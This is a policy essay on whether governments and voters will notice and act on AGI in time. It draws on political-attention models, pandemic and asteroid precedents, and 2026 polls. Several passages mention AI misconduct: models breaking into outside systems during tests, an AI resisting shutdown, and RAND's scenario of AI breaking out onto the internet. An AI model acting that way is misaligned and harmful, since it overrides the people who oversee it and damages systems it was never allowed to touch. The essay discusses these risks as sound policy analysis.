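By 2021 several companies were openly trying to build AGI. Gooen (2021) observed in *Why don't governments seem to mind that companies are explicitly trying to make AGIs?* that a company announcing a private nuclear arsenal would attract attention, but these companies got "crickets". In the discussion that followed on the Effective Altruism Forum, people offered several explanations.

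The simplest reason to expect late recognition was disbelief. Most commenters on the technology site Hacker News thought AGI was unrealistic. A forum member who worked in data science had never met anyone outside the effective altruism movement who seriously believed that superintelligent computers could take over the world within decades. A government that consulted ordinary computer scientists would probably have heard the same.

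Others thought officials grouped AGI with fusion power and the technology industry's other grand promises. One commenter guessed that, after so many failures, nobody in government wants to admit to believing in fusion in case it fails again and they look stupid. This is close to Yudkowsky's argument. Taking AGI seriously carried a further social risk, because many people in AI policy regarded talk of existential risk as a harmful distraction from present problems.

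Disbelief can't be the whole explanation. Jackson Wagner pointed to pandemic preparedness. In the second year of Covid, governments were neglecting better ventilation and advance work on vaccines, although the danger was obvious and these measures needed no risky breakthrough. Politicians also have to win the next election, and voters think even less far ahead than they do. David Manheim thought that if governments had reliable data that aliens would arrive in ten years, they would respond by "fighting about it and commissioning studies".

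Despite the silence, intelligence agencies could also have been following the companies in secret. Manheim explained that the agencies that notice a problem often can't respond in public. The Defense Department can't be seen to interfere in domestic business, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) can only enforce existing laws, and Congress, which could write new ones, is "really fundamentally broken". So even if Herd is right that national security officials will notice AGI before politicians do, those officials may lack the legal power to do much about it.

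Derek Shiller suggested that a late start might not matter, because a government that believed AGI was six months away could nationalise or shut down the company building it. Gooen replied that one part of the government might see a 5% chance of AGI arriving that soon while the parts able to act did nothing. Another commenter suspected that officials overrate the option of switching off the servers because force had worked against early digital currencies. That precedent may not apply to an AI that resists being switched off.

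### Disbelief in Congress, and the cost of belief

Disbelief continued after ChatGPT's release. In *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares cite an AI policy adviser. As of June 2025, the adviser said, Congress generally didn't seem to believe AI companies when they said they were working on superintelligence, though there were important exceptions.

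This is second-hand evidence from one unnamed person, relayed by two authors who want governments to do far more. But in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Mowshowitz wrote that the senators he watched that year also seemed to treat AI as a very important but normal technology. There were exceptions. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a House hearing that June at which Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi announced an AGI Safety Act and Representative Jill Tokuda discussed superintelligence as an existential threat.

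Yudkowsky and Soares also found that policymakers and people in the industry expected each other to solve the problem. Policymakers told them the companies had their AIs under control, while people in the industry said regulation would fix the problem. Google's chief executive, for instance, called the risk of human extinction "actually pretty high" but expected humanity to rally as the danger grew.

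Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Import AI 410* that belief wouldn't have been enough. He asks readers to imagine a senior policymaker already dealing with a land war in Europe, possible inflation, a looming collision between the United States and China, and seventeen groups planning attacks on the public. Then an earnest young person with a PhD explains that something like a god will arrive in two years and may kill everyone. To learn more, the policymaker has to take staff time from matters that constituents care about. The experts disagree about whether AI is hype, a boon that government should leave alone, or a mortal danger.

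Every possible response has drawbacks. Export controls anger a very large industry and raise international tension. A new institute takes people or money from other deserving causes. Voluntary commitments require negotiating with companies that have more staff and better information, which Clark compares to making "a trade deal with a superintelligence". A new law takes enormous political capital to pass, and opponents then scrutinize its effects for years. If all of it works, the policymaker has prevented or delayed a catastrophe that most people had never heard of. The expert who gave the warning will say that these steps were the minimum needed to gain more time.

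Clark doesn't offer this as an excuse for officials. It explains better than disbelief does why a government can reach the attention level and stay there, since talk is the only response with almost no downside for them. It also implies that stronger evidence will lead to action only if it reduces the downsides of acting, for example by frightening enough voters that a politician gains by acting.

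### What the events of 2026 have tested

Yudkowsky expected any general panic to be a coincidence, perhaps set off by a Hollywood film, and to concern "relatively trivial dangers". But developments in AI itself caused the alarm that spread through Washington in September 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Then the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports. Anthropic's head of alignment science, who was staying at the company, put the chance of AI killing humanity within a decade above 10%. Senator Chris Murphy spoke of a blind race to build a "death machine", and Representative Ted Lieu renewed his call for a kill switch.

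Grace's account fits these events better. She had suggested that a famous scientist's public warning works more like a fire alarm than a technical milestone does, because the scientist has taken responsibility for judging the danger. Coxon and the alignment lead took on a similar responsibility for members of Congress.

Embarrassment has also faded faster than Yudkowsky expected. In April, according to the AP report *Lawmakers Gathered Quietly to Talk About AI*, Representative Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked a panel whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction". Yudkowsky had also predicted that heads of major AI groups would still be writing articles against such worries when AGI was almost complete, but in June *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposed compulsory testing and a government power to block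 dangerous models. Amodei recalls that most policymakers were hard to convince while AI looked like an ordinary consumer product, and thinks the company's Mythos model made the evidence "undeniable". He has an interest in presenting his company's product as the turning point, but Yudkowsky and Soares also describe the earlier indifference.

The law of continued failure has also predicted government behavior poorly. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models offline a year after Congress mostly disbelieved the companies.

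Other parts of the case have held up. There is still no common knowledge that AGI is near, and respectable forecasts of its arrival differ by decades. In September the United States had no mandatory national framework for AI companies, and Washington hadn't agreed on how far regulation should go. The Commerce Department acted on models that already existed, which is easier than acting on a forecast. Amodei, who welcomes the government's early steps, worries that they are "at least a year out of step" with the technology.

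The view needs a standard for "too late", because otherwise its supporters can dismiss any response as too little. In 2021 Gooen listed signs that a government cared about AGI, including politicians talking about it in public, early legislation, detailed agency reports and the hiring of people who understand it. The first two have since appeared in Congress, but a government could show every sign on the list without gaining any power over AI companies. A stricter test is whether officials have binding power over the training of new models, and staff able to use it, before a company automates the work of its own researchers. A government that passed this test because of forecasts, without a disaster first, would refute the view.

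On the shortest forecasts, governments have until some time in 2027 to make AGI a national security priority before it arrives. If it arrives in 2050, as the median expert predicts, the politicians who became alarmed in 2026 were more than two decades early, and Congress could spend another ten years on a law without being too late.

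## The case that governments will prize AI without planning for AGI

Some people doubt that AGI will arrive as a distinct event, in which case it doesn't matter whether the deadline is 2027 or 2050. They expect security services to buy AI, use it for spying and fighting, and compete with rivals over it, but never to treat AGI as something separate. Writers disagree about whether this would be a serious oversight or good judgment.

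Official language can blur the distinction further. President Trump, promoting the government's new name for AI, told the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. If officials use that term for a program that sorts satellite photographs, they will need another one for AI that is more intelligent than its makers. Sinha (2026) argues in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that mythological language about AI, whether hopeful or fearful, distorts people's understanding and misdirects policy.

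### AI as a normal technology

The best-known argument against treating AGI as a separate event is *AI as Normal Technology*, which Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Their examples of normal technologies include electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change the world as slowly as those did, and people to keep control of it as a tool. In September 2025, they stressed in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

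The argument separates four steps that people often treat as one. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use a product, and diffusion is its spread through society, which may require new laws, habits and ways of organising work. Invention can be fast while the other steps stay slow. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factories gained little from it until their owners rearranged the buildings around production lines and changed how they trained and managed workers.

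Narayanan and Kapoor saw the same pattern in AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The health software company Epic made a sepsis detection tool that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its predictions relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

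If power comes from diffusing a technology, inventing it a few months early adds little power. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which had unmistakably worked and changed world politics at once. They expect no such threshold in AI, so a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give policymakers nothing to act on. There would be no way to tell when a "Manhattan Project for AGI" had finished or how much more to spend on it. In their view, America's real advantage over China in 2025 lay in cloud computing, digitisation and workforce training, which help AI to spread. Its lead in models was 6 to 12 months at most.

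Slow change would also give ordinary policy time to keep up. Regulators could deal with AI one industry at a time, as they have with aircraft and self-driving cars. On this view, a government does not need an AGI office as long as it is helping hospitals, banks and power companies use AI safely.

However, the 2025 essay excludes military AI because it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics, and a footnote in *AGI is not a milestone* excludes it too. The argument therefore needs extending before we can conclude much from it about security services. Part of it applies easily to armies, which also need years to retrain officers and rewrite doctrine. But Kapoor and Narayanan have since acknowledged that an attacker can do harm without going through slow organisational adoption. An intelligence service that breaks into foreign networks is such an attacker, and it could use a much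 better hacking model within days of getting one. Slow diffusion therefore gives it little reason to ignore a jump in AI ability.

### How Narayanan and Kapoor read 2026

The acknowledgement came in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) accepted that AI was affecting jobs slowly, but thought its dangers in hacking and biology, some of which even developers had not foreseen, might call for extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan consider a measure more extraordinary the more it restricts activity before anyone has shown harm, places burdens on companies for what others do with their products, and bypasses normal lawmaking.

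Kapoor and Narayanan think such measures would cost a great deal and achieve little. Controls on nuclear weapons work, to the extent that they do, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and freely available models trail the best ones by only a few months. They would rather governments used those months to build resilience, for example by fixing software flaws in hospitals and power grids and screening orders for synthetic biology. They point out that free programs have for years found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and that these programs became mainly defensive tools.

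Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that resilience depends on things the US government does badly. Congress has to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and somebody has to warn thousands of schools and small utilities. As of May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides of the debate support. This weakens the claim that ordinary policy can keep up with AI. Ordinary policy could keep up if it worked better, but a government that can't manage it may resort to emergency powers anyway, as they fear.

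In July, Narayanan told a machine learning conference in Seoul that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that recursively improves itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the slowest stage, in which organisations restructure their work around AI, had not really begun even in software engineering. His team had also tested models that three leading companies released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability here includes whether an AI agent succeeds every time at the same task, copes with small changes and can tell when it has failed, all of which matter to armies.

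Narayanan took the companies' plans for self-improving AI seriously but denied that success would automatically bring AGI or superintelligence. He expected AI to get better at making itself faster and more efficient, because computers can check those gains, but to make less progress on creativity, which nobody knows how to test well. In August he and Kapoor published two case studies under the title "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", according to their list of essays, *At a glance*. He presented the normal-technology view again in October on The Ezra Klein Show, in *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

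METR's study of Anthropic somewhat weakens this position. AI that speeds up research while people still run it makes the discontinuity Narayanan has in mind easier to imagine, though it isn't one yet. Narayanan and Kapoor had already called in 2025 for early warning systems for recursive self-improvement. A government that took this advice would need staff to measure how much research AI was doing inside the leading companies, which is the assessment level of commitment. So even the strongest argument against planning for AGI is compatible with monitoring one of the routes to it.

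### No fission moment

Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation with close ties to the US military, also oppose a crash programme, but they do want governments to plan for AGI. In March 2025 its vice president Jim Mitre asked a Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced that its next model could supply the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, described these problems:

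1. AGI might suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon", such as a first cyber strike that an enemy could not withstand.
2. It might shift the balance of power more gradually as armed forces adopt it, for instance by favouring those who hide over those who search, or large numbers of weapons over precise ones.
3. It might guide people without expertise through the steps of making dangerous weapons.
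4. It might act with enough autonomy to count as an independent actor in world affairs, for example after breaking out onto the internet.
5. The race to build it might cause instability or war, whether or not anyone succeeds.

In a longer RAND paper with the same title, Mitre and Joel Predd explain why these dangers don't yet justify a new Manhattan Project. In 1939, physicists could see a path from nuclear fission to a weapon, so a government could know what it was paying for. Nobody has shown how a better frontier AI model leads to a decisive weapon, so a crash programme would lack a defined goal. They still consider AGI plausible enough to plan for.

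The situation in 1939 was less clear than the comparison suggests. Fermi still doubted that year that a chain reaction in uranium was possible, so a government that waited for its leading physicist to be sure would have started late. The paper also predates the 2026 tests in which AI models broke into outside systems. Those incidents come closer to showing a path to a weapon than anything RAND could have cited, but it would be a cyber weapon, and a programme to build it would not need a definition of AGI.

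Mitre advised the senators that national security staff should understand the technology, test possible uses for it with enough computing power, and prepare for contingencies such as losing control of an AI or finding that China has moved ahead. A service that sees AI only as a useful tool would do much of the testing anyway. It would probably leave out the contingency plans, since they deal with events that no current user of AI has experienced.

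### The dangerous years before AGI

A government without such plans could be in danger long before AGI exists. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger lies in a long "pre-AGI zone", in which states can't tell how far their rivals have got or what they intend. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned her essay with RAND in 2025.

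Kreps starts from the security dilemma, Robert Jervis's account of how one state's attempts to protect itself make others feel less safe. When states can't distinguish defence from preparation for attack, they assume the worst, build up their own forces and may decide to strike before a rival gets stronger. Kreps thinks this uncertainty helped cause the repeated US-Soviet crises from 1945 to 1962. The uncertainty could be worse with AI because states can use satellites to count missiles but not to track progress in code and data. Private companies also lead the work, and their timetables may differ from their governments'.

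Kreps therefore favours reaching AGI quickly, if governments can track one another's progress through published tests, computing use and energy consumption. AGI might help to prevent wars by simulating how a blockade or sanctions would play out. By contrast, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher writing in the same RAND collection, thinks the speed of AI development is itself dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety and security. He expects AI to do nearly every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027.

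Kreps's proposal depends heavily on transparency. She acknowledges that a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive may lose out, and that China might see an advantage in secrecy. A fast race between secretive states would leave them just as confused, with less time to correct their mistakes. But her description of the danger doesn't depend on her remedy. She complains that armed forces are in a limbo where everyone knows transformative AI is coming but "no one wants to plan for it openly". This is close to the behaviour the third view predicts, and Kreps thinks it makes war more likely.

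Two other contributors disagree about how much would be at stake. James Fearon expects nuclear deterrence to survive AGI, because a defender can use decoys, move weapons unpredictably and disconnect systems from networks, while an attacker can never rehearse the whole operation. If Fearon is right, the country that comes second in the race won't be at the winner's mercy, and neglecting AGI as a military asset would do less harm than Aschenbrenner fears. Fearon worries more about small groups getting weapons of mass destruction, which nuclear deterrence does little to prevent. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that a leader who thinks a rival is about to gain the ability to launch a disarming first strike may attack to prevent it, even if no such strike is possible.

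### Prophets and experts

Belief in AGI may therefore be dangerous in itself, and some scholars think defence intellectuals believe in it too readily. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), another article for Perry World House, Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and security at Georgia Tech, compares their talk of AGI to religious prophecy about the end of the world. He criticises Aschenbrenner's essay, the AI Futures Project's scenario "AI 2027" and a posthumous book by Henry Kissinger. The book calls AI a key determinant of world order but also an "unselectively destabilizing force". Lindsay argues that contradictory premises can support any conclusion, and hence any policy.

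Not all of Lindsay's examples are contradictions, since a technology could strengthen the states that own it and also make relations between them less stable. He is more persuasive about incentives. AI companies, defence contractors and procurement offices benefit when a rival seems close to superintelligence, and the largest companies may also benefit from safety rules that smaller ones can't afford to follow. He thinks something similar happened with cyber threats, where exaggerated fears of catastrophic war distracted people from everyday espionage.

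Lindsay thinks armed forces should worry about ordinary failures. Machines can collect data, predict and shoot, but people still have to judge what is worth fighting for, and automation makes that judgment more important. Leaders might start a war because they expect too much of AI, or spend too much on machines and too little on people. A financial crash could follow if AI disappoints investors.

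Lindsay also puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero. His estimate rests on a strict definition, under which one system must exceed people in every kind of thinking, and on the philosophical claim that computers don't care about anything. But an AI doesn't have to care who wins a war to find a weakness in an air-defence network. Even if Lindsay is right about AGI in his sense, a government would learn little from that about machines that are superhuman only at hacking or AI research.

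In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the Georgetown political scientists Fisher and Severini give a milder reason not to defer to AI experts. After many of these experts signed the 2023 statement on extinction, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, presented the warning as the experts' view. Fisher and Severini think this hid a prior disagreement about whether AGI will transform society at all. They argue that the answer depends less on technical knowledge than on beliefs about history, such as whether exponential trends continue. In the 1900s, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from growth in coal extraction to predict that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Fisher and Severini want governments to consult a wider range of experts.

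That is sensible advice for forecasts about society decades ahead. On shorter-term forecasts, the company leaders did better in Todd's scoring, so a government that had dismissed them as self-interested would have been less accurate. A government can also avoid some of the problem of self-interest by hiring its own people to test the models.

### Waiting for clarity

The main objection to putting off planning for AGI is that governments will need the time they lose by waiting. *Radical Optionality* observes that delay has its own risks, even though uncertainty about AI makes it tempting. If officials start only when a company announces that it has automated its research, they will still be recruiting analysts and securing laboratories during the months when they most need both. Years passed between the discovery of fission and the first atomic bomb, which gave the Manhattan Project time to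 work. If automated research turns out to be AI's counterpart to fission, superintelligence might follow within months.

Defenders of waiting reply that early bets on a vague goal waste money and alarm rivals. Officials couldn't tell whether an AGI programme was on schedule, and the companies best placed to advise them would often be the ones receiving the money. A rival would have to guess what the programme was for, which would create the risks that Mueller describes. Fisher and Severini add that belief in AGI reinforces itself, because people who think it is coming feel pressure to build it first.

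The reply is a strong argument against a trillion-dollar crash programme, but a weak one against a small office that tests models and keeps plans up to date. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argues for building the capacity to respond to many possible futures. It assumes only that transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years, that its effects are deeply uncertain, and that governments will have to oversee it somehow, so its case doesn't need a confident forecast. The workshop report *AI National Security Scenarios* likewise advises governments to prepare for a full range of outcomes, including AGI or superintelligence within five years.

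Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of this, since they favour early warning and better information. They would object to giving officials standing power to block models, because they expect officials to extend such powers with each new technology and never give them up. The remaining dispute is about this authority level of commitment, where preparing early has real political drawbacks.

The vagueness of the term AGI is easier to deal with. In *The term AGI is almost useless*, Toner suggests that people who expect AI to bring a sudden change should name the milestone they think will trigger it, such as fully automated AI research. Officials could plan for the month when a company no longer needs human researchers, without first agreeing on whether its system is AGI. That plan would cover the event that matters most in forecasts with short timelines, even if it never used the term.

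## Whether public and elite attention follows the evidence

A plan tied to a named milestone is useful only if officials notice when the milestone is close. Optimists assume they will because attention grows with the evidence, while pessimists expect attention to lag until something forces it. Political scientists have studied this for half a century on issues such as pollution, health and transport, and mostly find that attention tracks the seriousness of a problem rather poorly.

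### Three models of political attention

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in an essay about environmental politics. It has five stages:

1. The problem exists, and may already be severe, but only experts and interest groups worry about it.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, which is also confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. People realise what a solution would cost, including the sacrifices it would demand of those who benefit from the way things are.
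4. Interest declines as people become discouraged or bored, usually while another issue is entering its second stage.
5. The problem drifts into a long limbo, with occasional revivals of interest.

Downs thought the cycle applied to problems that directly hurt only a minority, that arise from arrangements benefiting many people or a powerful few, and that stop being exciting. The dangers of AI have met the first two conditions so far. His model therefore predicts that alarm about AGI will rise, then fade once voters see what they would give up by slowing it down. But Downs also observed that the agencies and programmes created during the alarm usually outlive it. If the alarm led to an office with staff and legal powers, it might not matter much that voters had forgotten about AGI a year later.

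In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon describes three "streams" that run mostly independently. He based this model on interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy in the late 1970s. In the problem stream, statistics and disasters draw officials' attention to problems. In the policy stream, specialists spend years drafting proposals and criticising one another's, until a few workable and affordable ones survive. The politics stream consists of elections, the national mood and pressure from interest groups.

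In Kingdon's account, a "policy window" opens when a problem becomes pressing or the politics change. "Policy entrepreneurs" then present proposals they were already promoting as solutions to the new problem. The window soon closes because officials feel they have dealt with the problem, fail to resolve it, or turn to something else. If he is right, an alarming incident would lead to little action on AGI unless somebody had a proposal ready. Even then, the proposal adopted might fit the problem badly. If an AI broke into a bank, the readiest bill might cover bank security but not the training of new AI models.

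In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue that policy barely changes for long periods and then changes in bursts, a pattern they call "punctuated equilibrium", after a term from evolutionary biology. In their account, governments have to ignore most issues most of the time, so they leave each one to a small circle of agencies, committees and companies that share a favourable image of it. This circle responds to bad news with small adjustments. If critics change the image, or take the issue to a different committee or court, attention attracts more attention and policy can shift abruptly. In the 1950s, for example, such a circle promoted American nuclear power as progress, but by the 1970s the public mostly heard about its dangers, and after 1978 utilities ordered no new reactors for decades.

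Government budgets provide the best evidence for this model. Baumgartner, Jones and James True calculated the annual inflation-adjusted changes in several dozen categories of US federal spending authority since 1947. If officials responded in proportion to many independent pieces of news, these changes would roughly form a bell curve, because the sum of many small independent influences usually does. The actual distribution had a tall, narrow peak near zero, with fewer moderate changes and far more enormous ones than a bell curve would have. On a bell curve, a change more than five standard deviations from the average happens about once in 1.7 million cases, so a few thousand budget changes should include none.

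Jones and Baumgartner found that change is more abrupt where action is harder. Hearings and news coverage change fairly smoothly, laws less smoothly and budgets least of all. Sudden events such as wars and recessions could also explain sudden budget changes, but these differences suggest that much of the abruptness comes from the difficulty of getting institutions to act.

The model predicts that leaders will talk about AGI more and more for years while funding and legal powers barely change, and that a large jump will come late. It doesn't predict when. The direction of the jump would depend on the prevailing image of AGI at the time, so a government that saw AGI as an asset might spend heavily on a race to build it.

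### Asteroids and Covid-19

People often cite the search for dangerous asteroids as an example of evidence leading to action. In 1980, a team that included Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed that an impact had killed the dinosaurs. In 1992, at Congress's request, a NASA working group proposed a "Spaceguard" survey with six new telescopes, but Congress didn't pay for them. The following year, astronomers discovered a broken comet, Shoemaker–Levy 9, and calculated that it would hit Jupiter. About 20 fragments struck in July 1994, leaving dark marks, some as wide as the Earth, that amateurs could see through small telescopes.

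That summer, a House committee asked NASA for a plan to find large objects that might hit the Earth. In 1998, NASA committed to finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across within ten years, and it reached that target around 2011. In 2022, it crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit. Progress on smaller asteroids has been slower. In 2005, Congress told NASA to find 90% of those at least 140 metres across by the end of 2020, but by then astronomers had found fewer than half.

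This story is encouraging, though 18 years passed between the Alvarez theory and NASA's commitment. It fits Kingdon's model well because the astronomers had a proposal ready two years before the comet opened a policy window. Action was also unusually easy. The survey cost a few million dollars a year, no industry stood to lose from it, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path once they have tracked it. Nobody can calculate the arrival of AGI that way, and slowing it down would cost some of the world's richest companies a great deal. The part of the story that does carry over to AGI is that a congressional committee, a space agency and a small group of astronomers were enough, and the public never had to make asteroids a priority.

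Covid-19 is the usual counterexample. On 31 December 2019, Wuhan reported a cluster of pneumonia cases. China confirmed on 20 January that the virus spread between people, and the United States confirmed its first case the next day. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January. The US government restricted travel from China almost at once, but waited until 16 March, nearly eight weeks after its first case, to ask all Americans to avoid gatherings.

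American spending then jumped much as Baumgartner and Jones would expect. Congress provided $8.3 billion on 6 March and about $2.2 trillion on 27 March, roughly 265 times as much. The delay mattered because infections were growing exponentially, and infections that double every three days multiply by 128 in three weeks.

Other governments acted faster on the same evidence. Taiwan began inspecting passengers from Wuhan on 31 December. South Korean officials met test manufacturers on 27 January, when the country had four confirmed cases, and approved the first kit eight days later. In the United States, the official test kits were faulty, and regulators didn't let most other laboratories use their own until 29 February. Taiwan had suffered from SARS in 2003 and South Korea from MERS in 2015, and both had changed their laws and procedures afterwards. The lag wasn't inevitable, but most of the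 governments that avoided it had learned from an earlier disaster.

Delay was so harmful with Covid because infections compounded, and AI progress could compound too if AI speeds up AI research. Governments have had years of warning about AGI instead of weeks, which should help. But officials in 2020 at least knew what a pandemic was, whereas no government has experienced anything like AGI, and they might not get a chance to learn from an early mistake.

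### What Americans have told pollsters since 2023

Polls that repeat the same question over time can help show whether opinion about AI follows the evidence, but most surveys of attitudes to AI are snapshots, as Our World in Data points out.

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) provides one of the best series. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023, when ChatGPT was new. It has hardly changed since, at 51%, 50% and, in a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 52%.

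AI improved enormously during those last three years, so general concern doesn't rise in step with what AI can do. It seems to have responded to a product that anybody could try. But concern also didn't fade, as Downs would have led one to expect it to. Adults under 30 are an exception to the plateau. Their concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, perhaps partly because of jobs, since 73% of them now expect AI to reduce employment, up from 61% in 2024.

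Pew's question is about daily life, which may have little to do with AGI. The pollster YouGov has come closer by asking how concerned people are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". In April 2023, 19% of 20,810 American adults were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46% (YouGov 2023). That November, the total was 43% in a second YouGov survey of 1,989 adults. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a total of 36% a year later, from a survey of 1,110 adults with nearly the same wording. By June 2025, the total was back to 43%.

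The dip looks like the start of Downs's fourth stage. It is too large to be sampling error alone, though a change in survey methods could account for some of it. Downs described problems such as poverty and pollution, which stay much the same while the public loses interest, but AI keeps producing new events that can revive the alarm.

The recovery has also divided people politically. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in its latest results, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Evidence about AI reached both groups, so something else must explain why only liberals became more concerned. Distrust of technology billionaires or of the Trump administration's enthusiasm for AI could be part of the explanation. If concern about AGI becomes a partisan position,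 it may gain committed supporters in one party but lose the other party's votes.

Answers also depend heavily on the question. Asking people how concerned they are suggests there is something to be concerned about. In April 2023, the month of YouGov's first survey, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 adults for the most likely cause of human extinction, and 4% chose AI, while 42% chose nuclear war.

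### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

The largest surge of attention so far began on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, said he was leaving because AI companies were developing the technology unsafely and underestimating it, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Within two days, 100 million people had seen the posts, Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports.

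Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before. This time, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, important staff who were staying at Anthropic publicly agreed. Within days, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading American AI companies to cooperate in slowing development, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, say these calls added to the surge.

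As Grace's account would suggest, the surge followed a personal warning rather than the earlier break-ins by AI models. The surge is weak evidence that attention tracks danger, because its timing depended on when one employee, Coxon, decided to quit. If Coxon had stayed, the public would probably have been much calmer even though the technology was just as dangerous.

*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico survey of more than 2,000 adults in September. About two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The share was 70% among people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% among Trump voters. About 17% of respondents were "almost certain" that AI could wipe everyone out. Only 26% thought AI leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt.

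At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53%, little changed from March, so the events of September hardly moved opinion on that question. The surge may mostly have given people a reason to talk about a worry they already had.

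Large majorities now say they want the government to act on AI, though support varies with the policy proposed. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports 68% support for a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence. But only 48% in the Politico poll agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify pausing development.

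October's polls were similar. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) puts the share who think so at 64%, citing the AP-NORC Center. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which most voters thought that neither the Trump administration nor Congress was taking the risks of AI seriously enough.

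### Concern without priority

Voters can worry about AI without caring much about it when they vote, so these polls don't show that voters will reward politicians for acting on it. Polls that measure both worry and importance to voters find a wide gap between them. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed voters online early in the year. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports on a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June. Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) covers a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, commissioned for an organisation that Alex Bores had just launched. The AI industry had opposed Bores in his failed run for Congress.

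| Poll, 2026 | Concern | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose Research, early in the year | 57% think AI is advancing too fast | AI ranks 29th of 39 issues |
| The Argument, May–June | 27% think AI is likely to cause human extinction | 6% put AI among their top two issues |
| Gold, September | Half think AI is moving too fast | AI ranks last of 13 issues |

The most striking figures come from The Argument, which found that 27% of voters think extinction is likely, and that 25% of all voters think so but don't put AI in their top two issues. That leaves only about 2% who both think extinction is likely and make AI a priority. They are roughly one in fourteen of those who expect AI to end humanity, hardly more than the share of voters in general who treat AI as a top issue. Rounding makes this estimate imprecise, but believing in the danger plainly has little effect on what voters say matters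 most to them.

Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks the danger remains theoretical for people until they see it in their own lives. Other surveys support this. Pew found that 71% of adults expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. But YouGov found that the share of workers worried about losing their own job or hours to AI was 35% in both July 2023 and 2025. *Proceed with Caution* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the 1,000 voters surveyed in July by the think tank Third Way were most worried about immediate risks to themselves and their families. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents doing it on their own.

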